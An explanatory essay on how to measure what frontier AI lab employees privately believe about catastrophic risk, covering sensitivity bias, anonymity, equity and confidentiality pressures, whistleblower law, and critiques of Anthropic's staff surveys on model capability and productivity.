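# Measuring what AI lab employees privately believe about risk when honest answers are costly

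## What is being measured, and why is it hard?

Employees of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, see test results, internal arguments and near misses that outsiders don't. Legislators, investors and researchers want to know what these employees think about the risks. But employees who answer honestly could lose something by it, perhaps a colleague's goodwill or a promotion, and people who face such losses tend to answer less candidly.

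Survey researchers call a question of this kind a sensitive item, and they call the resulting gap between what a group reports and what is true of it sensitivity bias. The best-known form is social desirability bias, the habit of giving answers that others will approve of. For example, people over-report voting and under-report drug use. Since the 1960s, statisticians have built designs, collectively called indirect questioning, that estimate prevalence (the share of a group for whom the sensitive item is true) without revealing any individual's answer for certain. Whether these designs could work inside AI labs depends partly on who would be answering and what the survey is meant to measure.

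### Who the insiders are

Only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, an index page from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026). Google's, Meta's and Microsoft's AI staff work inside far larger companies, so they are harder to count.

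Many of the people in those headcounts work in sales, recruiting or accounting. Outsiders mostly want to hear from the researchers and engineers who train the models, the safety staff who test them, the policy staff who deal with governments, and some others who see decisions being made, such as security staff. This group is smaller, and the safety staff are a small part of it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

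The group's makeup also changes quickly. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024. Even if none of them had left, more than four in five of its employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. A year-old survey describes a different workforce, and someone who joined eight months ago cannot say much about how the company handled a release two years ago.

Public demand for insiders' views jumped in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many readers learned for the first time that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far more. Coxon also said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply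 internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks and race anyway (Fortune, 2026). Earlier that year, an Axios newsletter had said that most people at these companies "remain bullish" about steering the technology without damage to society. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and each is one writer's impression of several thousand people.

Company statements don't show what employees believe either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's share-sale filing closely, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". Whether or not he is right, a document written for investors is a poor guide to what engineers think. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute sends the labs 34 questions on whistleblowing, testing, internal deployment and safety teams, but the companies answer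 them, not individual employees. Staff opinion already informs official findings about risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based a finding about one model's capabilities primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees, then relied on that finding to reach one about risk.

### A belief, an observation and an attitude

Suppose a survey asks lab staff to mark each of these statements true or false:

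- I think the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is above 10 per cent.
- In the past year I saw my company skip a safety test that its own policy required.
- Frontier AI development should slow down.

The statement about catastrophe is a belief, the one about the skipped test is an observation, and the one about slowing down is an attitude. People constantly confuse these in public argument, usually by treating a high estimate of risk as support for a pause. But according to Coxon, Anthropic's staff reason that because the danger is great and no rival will be as responsible, their company should develop the technology first. A person can also want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks while thinking extinction is very unlikely.

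Attitudes can also depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found lab leaders and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, because they did not think their own company could safely slow down alone. An employee who thinks this would reject "my company should slow down" and accept "all companies should slow down together". The statement in the list above doesn't specify which is meant, so each respondent has to guess.

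The belief item is also imprecise. It does not define a catastrophe or give a date by which one would happen, and it groups someone who puts the chance at 11 per cent with someone who puts it at 60. A designer can specify the definition and the date, but the grouping is harder to avoid because the indirect designs work most simply with statements that are either true or false of a person.

Only the observation can be checked against records. In a survey of five companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment of a model, and the replies included "before", "partial" and "after". The dates of the test reports and the deployment would settle each case. The companies hold those records, so an outside researcher may never see them, but a regulator or a court could. Even for observations, the share of staff who report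 seeing the company skip a test doesn't show how many tests it skipped, because forty reports could describe one test or forty different ones.

Nothing comparable exists for beliefs and attitudes. The nearest thing is public action, such as signing a statement. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier companies. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, about a tenth of the headcount the company reported two months later. The signatures show what some employees will endorse openly, but not why the other nine-tenths of Anthropic's staff didn't sign. They may have disagreed, kept quiet out of caution, or never got round to it.

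### How an answer can mislead

Imagine three engineers who all mark the 10 per cent statement false.

Anna privately puts the chance at 25 per cent and worries that her manager will see the form. Her answer is insincere.

Ben sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent. He has never thought hard about the question, and the systems he works on seem harmless to him, so his estimate is probably badly calibrated. A person is well calibrated if their stated odds match actual frequencies, so that about one in ten of the things they call 10 per cent likely happen. Nobody can judge Ben's calibration from a single catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, though his record on smaller forecasts would offer a hint.

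Carl would have put the risk at 25 per cent when he joined the company. Since then he has acquired shares, friends and a sense of purpose there, and has gradually talked himself into believing the reassuring arguments. He now says 3 per cent, and he means it too.

Psychologists have long distinguished Anna's case from Carl's. A questionnaire that Delroy Paulhus published in 1991 has one scale for impression management, which is flattering self-description meant for an audience, and another for self-deceptive enhancement, which is the kind the person believes. Indirect questioning helps only with Anna, because it removes a reason to hide a belief, and Ben and Carl are hiding nothing. Even a design that worked perfectly would still return their 2 and 3 per cent. It would estimate how many employees hold a belief, not how likely the catastrophe is. Employees can also be honest but wrong about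 what they have observed, since they may misremember a test or not know that company policy required it.

Insincere answers can also exaggerate worry. Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In a team whose leaders talk openly about danger, employees may find it easier to express concern than to admit indifference, and a direct question would then overstate how worried they are. The direction of the bias may differ between labs, or between teams in the same lab.

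### Anonymity, confidentiality and deniability

Surveys offer respondents several kinds of protection, and people confuse the terms for them. Anonymity means that nobody, including the researchers, can link an answer to the person who gave it. Confidentiality means that the researchers can make the link but promise not to reveal it. A court order, leak or break-in can still expose who gave which answer, and the promise itself reassures some people but alerts others that there is something to worry about. Plausible deniability means that even someone who knows which answer a person gave cannot prove from it that the sensitive item is true of that person.

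An anonymous form can expose the people who answer it even if no one breaks a promise. Suppose twelve people at a lab test models for dangerous capabilities. The form asks for their employer, team, gender and year of joining, but not their name. Three of the twelve are women, and only one of those women joined before 2025. Anyone with the data file and a staff directory can find her row and read all her answers. Dropping the gender question would help her. But if all twelve reported that they had seen the company skip a test, publishing the team's result of 100 per cent would still reveal what each member said, without anyone having to identify a row.

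Deniability would protect the woman better in the first of those situations. If her row contains only a count of true statements, or a "yes" that a chance device might have produced, someone who finds the row still can't be sure what she saw.

Stronger anonymity also makes it harder to know who is answering. When AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, opened a survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, it had to explain how it would know that respondents worked there. It pointed to "verified entry points", meaning that it relied on how it recruited people as evidence of where they worked. This is a sensible compromise, but if only a known circle receives the link, an attacker can infer that every respondent belongs to it. And some employees want more cover than a trusted recipient can give. Of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*,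 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public list, even though their own bosses had signed the statement.

### Bias and noise

The indirect designs give respondents deniability by mixing something irrelevant into their individual answers, but the added noise makes the group estimate less precise. Whether the deniability is worth the lost precision can be calculated.

Suppose that 30 per cent of a lab's staff hold the sensitive belief, and a survey directly asks 400 randomly chosen staff whether they hold it. If a third of the believers deny it, the survey will report 20 per cent on average. The bias is the difference between that average and the true share, here 10 percentage points. Individual survey results will vary around 20 per cent depending on which 400 people are picked. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a reported share of 20 per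 cent among 400 people, it is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 400, or 2 percentage points.

Now suppose that an indirect question gets everyone to answer honestly. Its average is the true 30 per cent, so it has no bias, but its standard error is 8 points. Mean squared error puts the two kinds of error on one scale:

mean squared error = bias² + standard error²

For the direct question this gives 10² + 2² = 104, and for the indirect one 0² + 8² = 64. The square roots, about 10.2 and 8 points, are roughly each method's typical error. The indirect question is slightly more accurate, but a single run of it could easily come out at 20 per cent or at 40. The direct question's flaw is worse, because its usual 95 per cent margin, about two standard errors either way, would run from 16 to 24 per cent, which looks precise but excludes the true figure.

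More respondents shrink the standard error and do nothing to the bias. Both standard errors halve each time the sample quadruples:

| Respondents | Direct question: bias, standard error | Direct question: typical miss | Indirect question: bias, standard error | Indirect question: typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10, 4 | 10.8 | 0, 16 | 16 |
| 400 | 10, 2 | 10.2 | 0, 8 | 8 |
| 1,600 | 10, 1 | 10.0 | 0, 4 | 4 |

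*All figures are in percentage points. The typical miss is the square root of the mean squared error.*

With 100 respondents, the direct question is the better choice even though a third of the believers lie when asked directly. The two methods break even here at 240 respondents. If fewer people lied and the bias were only 5 points, the break-even point would rise to 960, because halving the bias quadruples the sample an indirect design needs to match the direct question. That is a modest sample for a national poll, but it may be most of one lab's technical staff.

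The example favours both methods by assuming that the people who answer resemble those who do not. When they differ, the estimates suffer from nonresponse bias, which hiding respondents' answers does not correct. The example also starts from a known truth of 30 per cent. A researcher studying a real lab has only the two estimates, say 20 and 31 per cent, and must decide whether the gap comes from people lying in response to the direct question, from chance, or from respondents misunderstanding the indirect one. Records might eventually settle a question about a skipped safety test, but for a question about beliefs about catastrophe, confidence in the method has to come from cases where the truth was known.

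## What does an honest answer cost an AI lab employee?

Anna, the engineer who hides her 25 per cent estimate, has her manager in mind when she fills in the form. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, built a general theory from situations like hers. They call it social reference theory. It holds that sensitivity bias arises only when four conditions are met together:

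1. The respondent has some person or group in mind while answering. Blair and colleagues call this a social referent, and it can be the respondent herself.
2. She believes the referent can work out her answer, at least roughly.
3. She believes the referent prefers a particular answer.
4. She believes that giving a different answer would cost her, or someone else, something.

If any of the four conditions is missing, an ordinary direct question may work well enough. The last three concern what the respondent believes, which may be wrong. Staff who think their company might look at the forms will distort their answers even if it never would. Respondents do make mistakes of this kind. For example, people who answered the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion polls in African countries, disagreed widely about who sponsored it.

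In the theory, the consequences of an honest answer can be much worse than embarrassment. People who falsely claim to have voted are mostly avoiding shame, but people who praise a dictator to a pollster may be avoiding prison. Lab employees fall somewhere between the two. Their employer is a powerful referent, as the state was for Russian voters in one study that Blair and colleagues cite, but it can punish them only financially and professionally.

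| Who the employee has in mind | Could they learn the answer? | What they might prefer to hear | Cost of a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Yes, if the survey runs on company systems or the data leak | "No" to skipped tests; on catastrophe, it depends on the company | Job, unvested shares, promotion |
| Colleagues | Roughly, if someone publishes results for a small team | The team's usual view | Friction, lost trust |
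| Future employers | Only after a leak or a public row | Discretion, whatever the view | Fewer job offers |
| Journalists and their readers | Only after a leak | Alarm, which makes a better story | Unwanted attention |
| The survey's sponsor | Yes, on an ordinary form | Whatever the employee guesses the sponsor hopes for | Mild embarrassment |
| Herself | Always | An answer that fits the job she does | Discomfort |

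*The entries are informed guesses, and they will differ from person to person.*

The employee's self-image is the hardest of these to deal with, because no survey design can hide her answer from her. Self-image helped Carl talk himself into a lower estimate, but it can also push estimates up. For example, a safety researcher may resist a low figure because it suggests her work matters less than she had hoped.

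### Who could find out

Some employees have concrete reasons to think their employer could trace an answer. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and identify which employees had seen the leaked material. AIWI took the case from public sources and did not ask the company about it. Finding press leaks is very different from reading survey forms, but an employee who has heard of the tool may not be reassured by an outside researcher's promise of anonymity, especially if the invitation arrived at her work address.

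Employees can also lie to change the published figure, even if they don't fear exposure. Someone with shares may dread a headline saying that half the staff expect a catastrophe, while someone who wants regulation may welcome it. This motive doesn't depend on anyone learning who said what, so social reference theory leaves it out and hiding individual answers doesn't weaken it. But among 400 respondents, one answer to a direct question shifts the result by only a quarter of a percentage point, so most people probably won't lie for this reason.

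### Shares, secrecy and careers

Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which typically vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. An employee who leaves usually forfeits the unvested shares. Even a small grant can be worth more than a house at the valuations reported for Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

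Suppose Anna has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will lose her job if she answers honestly. Her expected loss is $2 million × 0.001, or $2,000, and she gains nothing by answering. If a better-designed question lowers her estimate of that chance to one in 100,000, the expected loss drops to $20. Indirect questioning can reduce only the probability of losing the shares, not their value, and it helps only if she believes it protects her.

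Departing OpenAI employees once risked losing their vested shares if they kept their right to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving in 2024, had to choose between that right and nearly $2 million in vested equity. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, even though, according to AIWI, the shares made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in May 2024, and The Information reports that it has since removed the policy. By then, according to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the terms had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five had publicly confirmed their release.

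These terms applied to departing employees, so they did not directly penalise a serving employee for answering a survey. They would have made former employees, who might otherwise seem the freest to answer, rather poor informants. Serving staff who remember the episode may also distrust the company's current promises.

Confidentiality duties are still in force. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but make exceptions for reports to managers and regulators. It also said it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses, except where an individual and the company have agreed not to disparage each other. Confidentiality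 clauses matter much more for some survey items than for others. Anna can say that she puts the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent without revealing a company secret, but she may well reveal one if she says she saw her company skip a safety test.

Damage to careers is harder to document, because an employer that punishes someone for candour has reason to give another explanation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, observe that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in a case like this. Whatever the truth, the uncertainty affects the employees who stay, because they cannot rule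 out that she was fired for speaking up.

Someone who falls out with one lab has only a handful of others to apply to, so even a small chance of being known as a troublemaker could be a strong deterrent. Known whistleblowers have fared better than this suggests. Of the six named people or groups whose cases AIWI documents from AI and large technology companies, three went on to found organisations and one still works at Microsoft, the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed. AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and well-known people may find new work more easily, so these six are weak evidence of the usual outcome. All six also did something far more conspicuous than answering a questionnaire.

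### What the law protects

The main American statute is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or to prevent those disclosures by contract. The rule is therefore limited to certain employees, certain disclosures, and frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

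Under SB 53, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include thefts of a model and losses of control that injure people. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition might cover everyone who works on information security if read broadly, or only part of the safety team if read narrowly. A court may have to decide which reading applies. The definition excludes contractors, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier draft included them, and a California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments.

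The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The Act limits that term to the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Anna's general sense that things are going badly would not qualify.

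SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It doesn't list journalists, academics or the public. A covered employee therefore has a claim under SB 53 if her company retaliates against her for telling the attorney general about a dangerous violation, but not for putting the same facts on a university's questionnaire.

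Employees who are not "covered" have some protection too. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 made several kinds of safety failure illegal. For example, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) can be fined up to $1 million for not following its own published safety framework. The general law therefore protects any employee who reports that the company skipped a test its framework required. The same rule makes the survey item about skipped tests more sensitive, because a high number of "yes" answers could lead the authorities to a violation.

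An employee who does sue under SB 53 is in a fairly strong position. Once she shows that retaliation for a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI calls "meagre". The Act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But if an employee uses it in good faith without meeting the higher standard of "reasonable cause", and her identity comes out and the company retaliates, she has no claim under SB 53's own retaliation rule.

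Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. It also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Because it covers breaches of law, it doesn't protect an employee who voices an opinion about lawful but frightening research.

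In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports made inside the company or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, according to PolicySoup's summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. An employee could report a "substantial and specific" danger without identifying a broken law or showing that the danger meets California's threshold of 50 casualties. The bill stalled in committee, and in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August.

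Federal legislation could also take protection away, because federal law can override SB 53. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, though it has its own whistleblower section (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An employee deciding today how much to say cannot be sure which rules will apply when someone reads her answer.

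The labs' own policies fill some of the gaps. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covers reports of credible safety concerns, even when nobody has broken a rule, and of pressure to suppress them. It protects current employees and contractors and allows anonymous reports. Asked about disclosures to outsiders, OpenAI chose the most generous option on the form, but added that the policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws or regulations. That wouldn't include a pollster and may not include a journalist. The policy sets no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report.

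The Information has since reported that OpenAI updated this policy, following similar steps by Anthropic. The article also says that both companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned for labs to publish their policies, a company the article does not name sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

All these protections were written for people who want to report wrongdoing. They give Anna little reason to be frank in a survey about her beliefs, though they may reassure her if they make her employer slower to punish anyone.

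### People who spoke anyway

Many insiders have nevertheless been candid in 2026, some without visible consequences. The largest group signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. This mild statement asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It accused no employer of anything, and Anthropic employees who signed it were agreeing with their chief executive.

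The aftermath of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is better evidence. Coxon had already given up his job when he criticised Anthropic, but two colleagues who backed parts of his account kept theirs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. At Anthropic, a senior safety researcher can apparently say "above 10 per cent" in public under his own name. A junior engineer, or someone at a company whose leaders talk differently, may not feel able to, and neither man was reporting that he had seen his employer break a safety rule.

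In November more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about models the companies had not released. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Criticism of this kind is much riskier for an employee than estimating the odds of extinction, and the article names none of the critics. AIWI found sixteen further cases in the year to February 2026 in which insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Some employees seem able to speak openly on some subjects, but only anonymously on others.

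None of this shows how common a view is. The number of people who speak out is a product:

speakers = staff × share who hold the view × share of holders who speak

Anthropic and OpenAI together employ roughly 10,000 people. Suppose 24 of them told Mills that the newest models are too dangerous to release. They could be about one in four of 100 employees who hold that view, or about one in 200 of 5,000 who do. A reader sees only the 24, so the article fits a small, determined minority and half the workforce equally well. Reporters also look for people with something alarming to say, and an engineer who thinks the new models are fine has no particular reason to call one.

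Petitions have the same weakness. Nobody circulates a statement for employees who are content with the current pace, so there is no count of them to compare with the number of signatures. In a survey of randomly chosen staff, contented and worried employees would at least get the same question. They might still answer dishonestly, with some overstating their worry and others understating it.

### When worry is the approved answer

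Which way an answer is skewed depends on the third condition, what the employee thinks others want to hear. At Anthropic, worry about catastrophe is close to company policy. In June 2026 the company became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, an ambitious newcomer has a reason to sound concerned. On a team that ships products, the same newcomer may conclude that colleagues prefer to hear confidence.

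The approved answer can also differ from question to question at the same lab. An Anthropic employee might say freely that AI could kill everyone, but hesitate to say that Anthropic should stop training models whatever its rivals do. She may also misjudge what her colleagues believe, and people who don't know where others stand can conform to a majority that doesn't exist. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes a letter about military uses of AI, in which employees of the two companies wrote that the government's pressure on their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

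For example, a survey might directly ask a safety team and a product team, each with 100 people, whether they think the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent.

In the safety team, 60 people believe it and 40 don't. Half of those 40 say they do, because everyone around them seems to. In the product team, 40 people believe it, and half of them say they don't.

| Team | Staff | Truly believe it | Say they believe it | Bias |
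|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | 60 | 80 | +20 points |
| Product | 100 | 40 | 20 | −20 points |
| Both | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

This arithmetic uses a rule from Blair and colleagues. Over-reporting equals the share who lack the belief multiplied by the fraction of them who claim it, here 0.4 × 0.5. Under-reporting equals the share who hold the belief multiplied by the fraction of them who deny it, also 0.4 × 0.5. Biases of 20 points are large, since Blair and colleagues typically found less than 10 points, but smaller ones would cancel in the same way.

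The overall figure of 50 per cent is right, although one person in five gave a false answer. A researcher who checked it with an indirect question that everyone answered honestly would get 50 per cent again and might conclude that nobody was hiding anything. But the gap between the teams is 60 points in the survey and really only 20, so anyone who read the results by team would think the teams disagreed much more than they do.

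Such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. If the product team had 300 people and behaved the same way, the true figure for the whole company would be 45 per cent and the survey figure would be 35 per cent. The company-wide bias therefore depends on how many people from each team answer, and it can change from year to year just because the company has hired more salespeople.

A researcher who suspects this has to decide before the survey which teams to analyse separately. Blair and colleagues suggest testing such hunches by asking respondents, in surveys or focus groups, what they think the relevant people want to hear. An engineer may answer that question more freely than the one about catastrophe, because she can describe her team's expectations without saying whether she shares them.

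## What have lab employees said when asked directly?

The most closely examined survey of lab employees had only 16 respondents. Anthropic asked them whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of the company's junior researchers, and their answers were the main support for a finding in its February 2026 risk report. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, obtained the questions and published a detailed review in May.

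### Sixteen answers about one model

The finding concerned automated research. A model that could run AI research without people might speed up AI development so much that nobody could keep it safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to this, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, a grade the company calls L4. Tests could no longer show whether that was true, since the model already scored near the maximum on most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on what its staff thought.

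The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45. Even if all 16 respondents had ticked that box immediately and sincerely, Anthropic could not have concluded that the danger was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

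The wording also hinted at an answer. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a level in its safety policy that brings stricter precautions, and told staff in the first line that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. The table containing the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not object to telling staff the purpose, but it thought the title, the opening and the label could all nudge them towards describing the model as less capable than it was. An employee reading the form could guess that such an answer would make less work for the colleagues using it.

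Five of the 16 nevertheless chose something other than the lowest option at first. Anthropic messaged those five directly, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a no. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

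The first-round count was five out of 16, or 31 per cent. If the 16 had been a random sample of research staff, the standard error would have been about 12 points, so the true share could have been anything from a small minority to roughly half. The final count was zero out of 15, and the entire change came from private conversations.

Conversations like these can skew a result even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose that four of 16 employees think a model meets a threshold, but the question is confusing. Two of the four misread it and answer no, while three of the other twelve misread it and answer yes, so five people say yes. If the company asks only those five what they meant, the three who misread the question change their answers and the count falls to two. Asking all 16 would also have corrected the two mistaken no answers, bringing the count to four.

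Still, asking people what they meant is sensible when a question has evidently confused them. METR worried that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges, and it classed the follow-up as a minor issue.

METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but largely on other grounds. Its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original risk report. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of how long each of them had used the model. Anthropic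 could have vetoed the review but did not.

METR classed the title, the label and the follow-up messages as minor problems, though all three might have made people less candid. It also classed the small sample as minor. The problems it called significant included the coarse answer options and its doubt that staff could accurately judge the model's effect on their work, however hard they tried.

### Honest estimates of productivity

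METR's doubt came from a trial it ran in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers. It randomly chose which of their tasks they could do with AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls in an analysis of Anthropic's productivity that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They had no obvious reason to lie, but they had still misjudged their own work.

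Anthropic's staff may have done the same. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower" because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or exactly what the question meant. An earlier staff survey about Claude Opus 4.5 found a median gain of two times and a mean of more than three among heavy users, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*. A mean that far above the median usually comes from a few very large answers, and this survey had fewer than 20 respondents.

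The fourfold figure first appeared in the technical report that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that Anthropic had neither defined "productivity uplift" nor published the question. The phrase can mean at least three different things:

- how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are now with it
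- how many times more staff of the same quality the company would need without AI
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

Someone could honestly give three different numbers. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the first was about 1.55, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The choice of definition matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. Redwood estimated how much of a speed-up in staff work would reach the overall pace. In its rough model, staff who work four times faster with the same computing power improve algorithms 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times faster. Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress in the model, and larger training runs for the rest:

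overall speed-up = ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

By this calculation, a true fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to the threshold, and a gain of about 5.3 times would reach it. Anthropic had said that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, but if Redwood interpreted the 130 answers correctly, the uplift would need to be only about a third larger.

METR tried to define its terms better when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become). The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording.

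Both answers can be sincere and correct. For example, a researcher with a 40-hour week might spend 38 hours on her main project at her usual pace and two hours getting a model to build a chart-filled web page that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 78 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a speed-up of nearly two times. But if the web page is worth no more to her team than two hours of her usual work, AI hasn't increased the value of what she produced that week. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on even without AI. METR still suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about their current tasks, including those they took on only because AI made them quick to do.

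Seven respondents said on at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR found public examples of the work for two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. It also found that its own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial and might have corrected their estimates because of it, or overcorrected. They might also have given the answer they thought suited a METR employee, and a survey can't show which of these explanations is right.

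METR found many respondents through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's own contacts, so the sample was not random. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR paid around 70 per cent of the participants an average of $200 each.

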